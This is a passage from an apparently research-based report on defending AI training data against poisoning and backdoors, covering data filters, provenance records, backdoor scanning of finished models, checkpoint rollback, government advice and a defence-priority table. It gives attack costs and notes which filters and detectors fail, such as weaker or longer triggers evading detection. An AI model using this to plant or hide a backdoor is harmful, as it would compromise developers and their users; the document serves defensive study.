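*TARE* argues that the useful figure for a filter is how much it adds to the attacker's budget, and found no defence paper that reports it. Readers can estimate it from the share of poison a filter catches. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for captioned images on 19 poisoned datasets. The filter caught 98.4 percent of the poison on average and wrongly removed 5.4 percent of the clean data. At that average, an attacker would need about 62 times as many poisoned items to get the same number past the filter.

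However, an attacker who knows about the filter would choose the attack it handles worst. TraceGuard caught at least 90 percent in every test, so the safer estimate is that it multiplies the attacker's work by ten. The three rival filters caught between 7.4 and 46.9 percent on average, which would less than double the work. A tenfold increase can be enough to block an attack where supply is limited. Someone who needs 1,000 pictures captioned "apple" might find them on lapsed domains that are for sale, but there may not be 10,000.

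Filters for fine-tuning text have done much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tried three programs that look for unusual text. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. Even against the best, an attacker would therefore have to submit less than twice as many examples to get the same number through.

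Some poison gets past every filter researchers have tried on it. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* passes a preference from one model to another through training text that appears harmless. It survived 11 defences that act on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. Knowing exactly how the attacker had made the poison did not help the defender remove it. Filtering against this attack discards some of the developer's data and adds almost nothing to the attacker's costs.

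The share of poison caught can also mislead about safety. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes only the labels of training pictures. Changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels planted a backdoor that worked on 99.7 percent of the pictures carrying the trigger. Dey and Islam then removed suspicious examples in several ways and retrained the model each time to measure how much of the backdoor remained.

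In one test, the strongest published defence stopped the attack by deleting 20 percent of every class, or 10,000 pictures, at least 8,500 of which had correct labels. A simpler check used an image model that had not been trained on the labels to compare each picture with the average picture in each class. It deleted about 6 percent of the pictures, and the retrained model was more accurate and less vulnerable. On three harder pairs of classes, though, about a quarter of the attack survived this check.

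On two of the four pairs, another method was better at ranking poisoned labels above clean ones but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. Past a certain point, catching more poison stopped reducing the attack's success. The simple formula for filters assumes that only the number of surviving items matters, but these results show that which ones survive also matters.

### Recording where data came from

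A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA with other US, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends keeping this record in a database that allows only additions, with a digital signature on every change. If someone alters the data later, the signatures no longer match. The report advises developers to check the database before each training run and abort if the check fails.

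Hashes and signatures make it hard to tamper with data that a developer already holds, but they don't protect against a bad source. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide from New Zealand's cyber-security centre and its partners abroad, points out that they only show that data matches its source. If a crawler faithfully copied a comment that an attacker had planted, the record for that comment would still be valid.

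Provenance is more useful for deciding which data to trust less. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. At the rates in their samples, dropping these pages entirely would remove about 0.8 percent of a developer's crawl. An attacker would then have to use pages that require accounts, which costs up to 31 cents a comment instead of five. Dropping the pages is worthwhile, although some of them will contain useful discussions.

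Comparing successive crawls helps more when moderators delete more of the planted comments between crawls. If they delete half, the attacker has to post twice as many. Nobody has measured the share they delete, and it will be close to zero on abandoned blogs. Comparing whole pages is less useful because honest websites also change a lot, so a large edit is not a reliable warning sign.

*AI Data Security* also suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Requiring ten sites would multiply the number of placements an attacker needs by ten, but would also discard most pictures that appear only once. An attacker who owns many sites could meet the requirement cheaply, and the Pravda network already has about 150.

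### Testing finished models for backdoors

A developer who can't check all the data can test the trained model instead. The largest study of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One searches a model's weights for unusual patterns, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other, called trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, but needs far more computing.

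An attacker may escape detection by accepting a less reliable backdoor. The four best detectors in one TrojAI round perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. On a set that included 12 models with weaker triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst of the four did roughly as well as guessing. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

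Tests for backdoors can also raise false alarms, because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look like planted triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that flagged every backdoor tried, but also two of six clean models when their developers had used a different learning rate. Rescaling the weights removed both false alarms. For one of the model families, the test's threshold is based on a single clean model.

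*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scan that takes 6.6 to 145.6 seconds per model, which costs at most about 12 cents if computing costs three dollars an hour. The scan identified four of five backdoored models, but rated the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". A user could reject the four with some confidence but would have no grounds for trusting any of the others. The researchers refined the scan on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones.

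Searching for triggers gets more expensive as the triggers get longer. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) starts by trying every single token, keeps the ten best, and then tries adding further tokens to those. Finding a two-token trigger takes about 21 times as long as the first scan, and a three-token trigger about 51 times. Both figures fit the formula

search time ≈ first scan × (1 + 10 × (2 + 3 + … + J))

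where J is the number of tokens in the trigger. By this formula, a ten-token trigger would take 541 times as long. If the first scan cost three dollars, the full search would cost about $1,600, while the longer trigger would cost the attacker almost nothing. The search also works only if part of the trigger already has some effect, because otherwise the right tokens would not be among the ten it keeps.

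Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a treated model may still have part of the backdoor. Treatment can also damage a model that was never poisoned. In an exploratory test in *TARE*, the cheapest extra training that removed a language model's backdoor lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 5.4 points, and the same training lowered a clean model's score by 5.7 points. A developer who treated every model as a precaution would take a similar loss on each one, even if nobody had attacked.

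### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can return to one from before the poisoning, but finding one early enough is difficult. *TARE* calculates that if 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the training data, the first will appear after about 0.4 percent of training. A checkpoint from before then is almost untrained, so going back to it means repeating nearly the whole run.

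Retraining the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, would cost very roughly $42,000. This estimate uses the standard rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and assumes a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour. The attacker's 250 documents would cost about $2 to write. Retraining removes what the attacker gained, but it costs the defender far more than it costs the attacker to try again.

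Returning to an earlier checkpoint costs much less if all the poison came from one source that the developer added late in training. A provenance record can show when the source was added, so it is worth keeping even though it cannot reveal whether the data was bad. A developer with a checkpoint from just before the poisoning may not have to discard everything the model has learned since. In *TARE*, moving one poisoned model's weights 5 percent of the way back toward its earlier checkpoint cut the backdoor's success rate from 98 to 10 percent without reducing the model's general ability.

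### What governments ask of developers

*AI Data Security*, which government agencies published in May 2025, contains the most detailed official advice on these attacks. The agencies ask dataset makers to publish a hash for every file, periodically download the content at their links again, and investigate any changes. They ask users to discard files that fail the hash check. For sites such as Wikipedia, they recommend copying pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. They also want developers to require suppliers to certify that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data.

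The agencies admit that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" and that they cannot prescribe an exact method. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist. Following this advice would rule out most of the available text for a small developer of language models.

Two points in the advice need correcting. The agencies give 60 dollars as the price of an effective attack, but Carlini and colleagues showed only that 60 dollars buys access to a dataset. The agencies also recommend adding clean data so that the model "forgets" false information. This might work for some of it. But Souly and colleagues found five months later that extra clean data barely changes the number of documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor, so buying more would add almost nothing to that attacker's cost.

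Agencies from eight countries published a broader guide to the AI supply chain on 6 March 2026, according to NCSC-NZ. They ask developers to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to maintain a list of every dataset, model and piece of software in a product. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists isolating and testing data among the main additions since an earlier edition. The agencies argue that preventing data risks is often more effective than detecting them, which fits the poor results of many filters and model tests.

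The 2026 guide also recommends training several models on different data and investigating any whose outputs differ. The agencies acknowledge that this may be impractical where the risk is low. They leave each organisation to set its own priorities, so a developer with a limited budget still has to compare costs.

### What to protect first

The ranking below is a judgment based on published prices and likely payoffs. A component ranks higher if attacking it is cheap compared with the payoff, or if an inexpensive defence would make a large difference. The last two columns show each component's priority for defence against a fraudster who wants money and against a hostile state.

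| Component | Present cost of an attack | Payoff | Ease of defence | Fraudster | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of open-weight models | Under $100, plus distribution | High if a valuable target runs one | Easy: check the file against the original release | 1 | 3 |
| Voting leaderboards | $440 without defences | High for a model's developer | Moderate: accounts, limits and vote checks | 2 | 6 |
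| Benchmarks | $48 to $72 for one test | High for a model's developer | Hard: experts must keep writing new questions | 3 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning data and labels | $75 to $150, plus access | High for a backdoor | Moderate: vet contributors and record changes | 4 | 1 |
| Lists of image links | $60 for access | Uncertain | Easy, but hashes discard good images | 5 | 4 |
| Crawled web text | $315 for 250 comments, $640,000 for an agent backdoor | Low for most sellers, high for a backdoor | Hard: many sources and weak filters | 6 | 2 |
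| Wikipedia dumps | About 3,850 edits for 250 copies | Low for most sellers | Easy: random order or a holding period | 7 | 5 |

If the attacker is a fraudster, model copies rank first because the attack is cheap and the defence is almost free. Benchmarks are cheaper to corrupt than leaderboards, but they rank lower because replacing questions costs far more than limiting votes. Although copying Wikipedia in random order ranks low, it would cost so little that there is no reason to delay it until the other defences are in place.

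### If the attacker is a state

Governments and their advisers are taking data poisoning seriously. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. Israel's national cyber directorate and its defence ministry's research arm supported the think tank INSS's 2026 study of poisoning. Both are reasons to consider an attacker who doesn't need to make a profit, though neither is evidence that a state has corrupted a model.

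A new filter that removed 99 percent of planted comments would raise the price of getting 250 of them into the training data from $315 to about $31,500, which would deter most sellers but hardly any government. A state can also wait two years for a model to be trained on the text, and may be able to get phone numbers from its own telecoms companies instead of buying them.

A filter can still stop a state, mainly by making the attack too large to hide. Planting the backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious command would take about 12.8 million comments at present filter rates. With the same 99 percent filter, it would take 1.28 billion and cost $64 million. A state could afford that, but Common Crawl's August 2026 collection has only about 73 million pages with comments, so the attacker would have to post an average of more than 17 comments per page without anybody noticing.

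A state may recruit an employee or contractor instead of going through the public web. Reese and colleagues warn that people with legitimate access can more easily poison datasets or insert triggers. Filtering data at the point of collection does not stop examples added later, so all of them reach the model. Fine-tuning data therefore moves to first place in the ranking, because a handful of examples can be enough at that stage.

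The best defences against an insider are signed records of every change, approval by a second person and tests of the finished model. Nobody has published what these cost a large developer. With signed records, the insider would at least have to sign the change in their own name or steal a colleague's credentials, and investigators could use the records to find which examples to remove.
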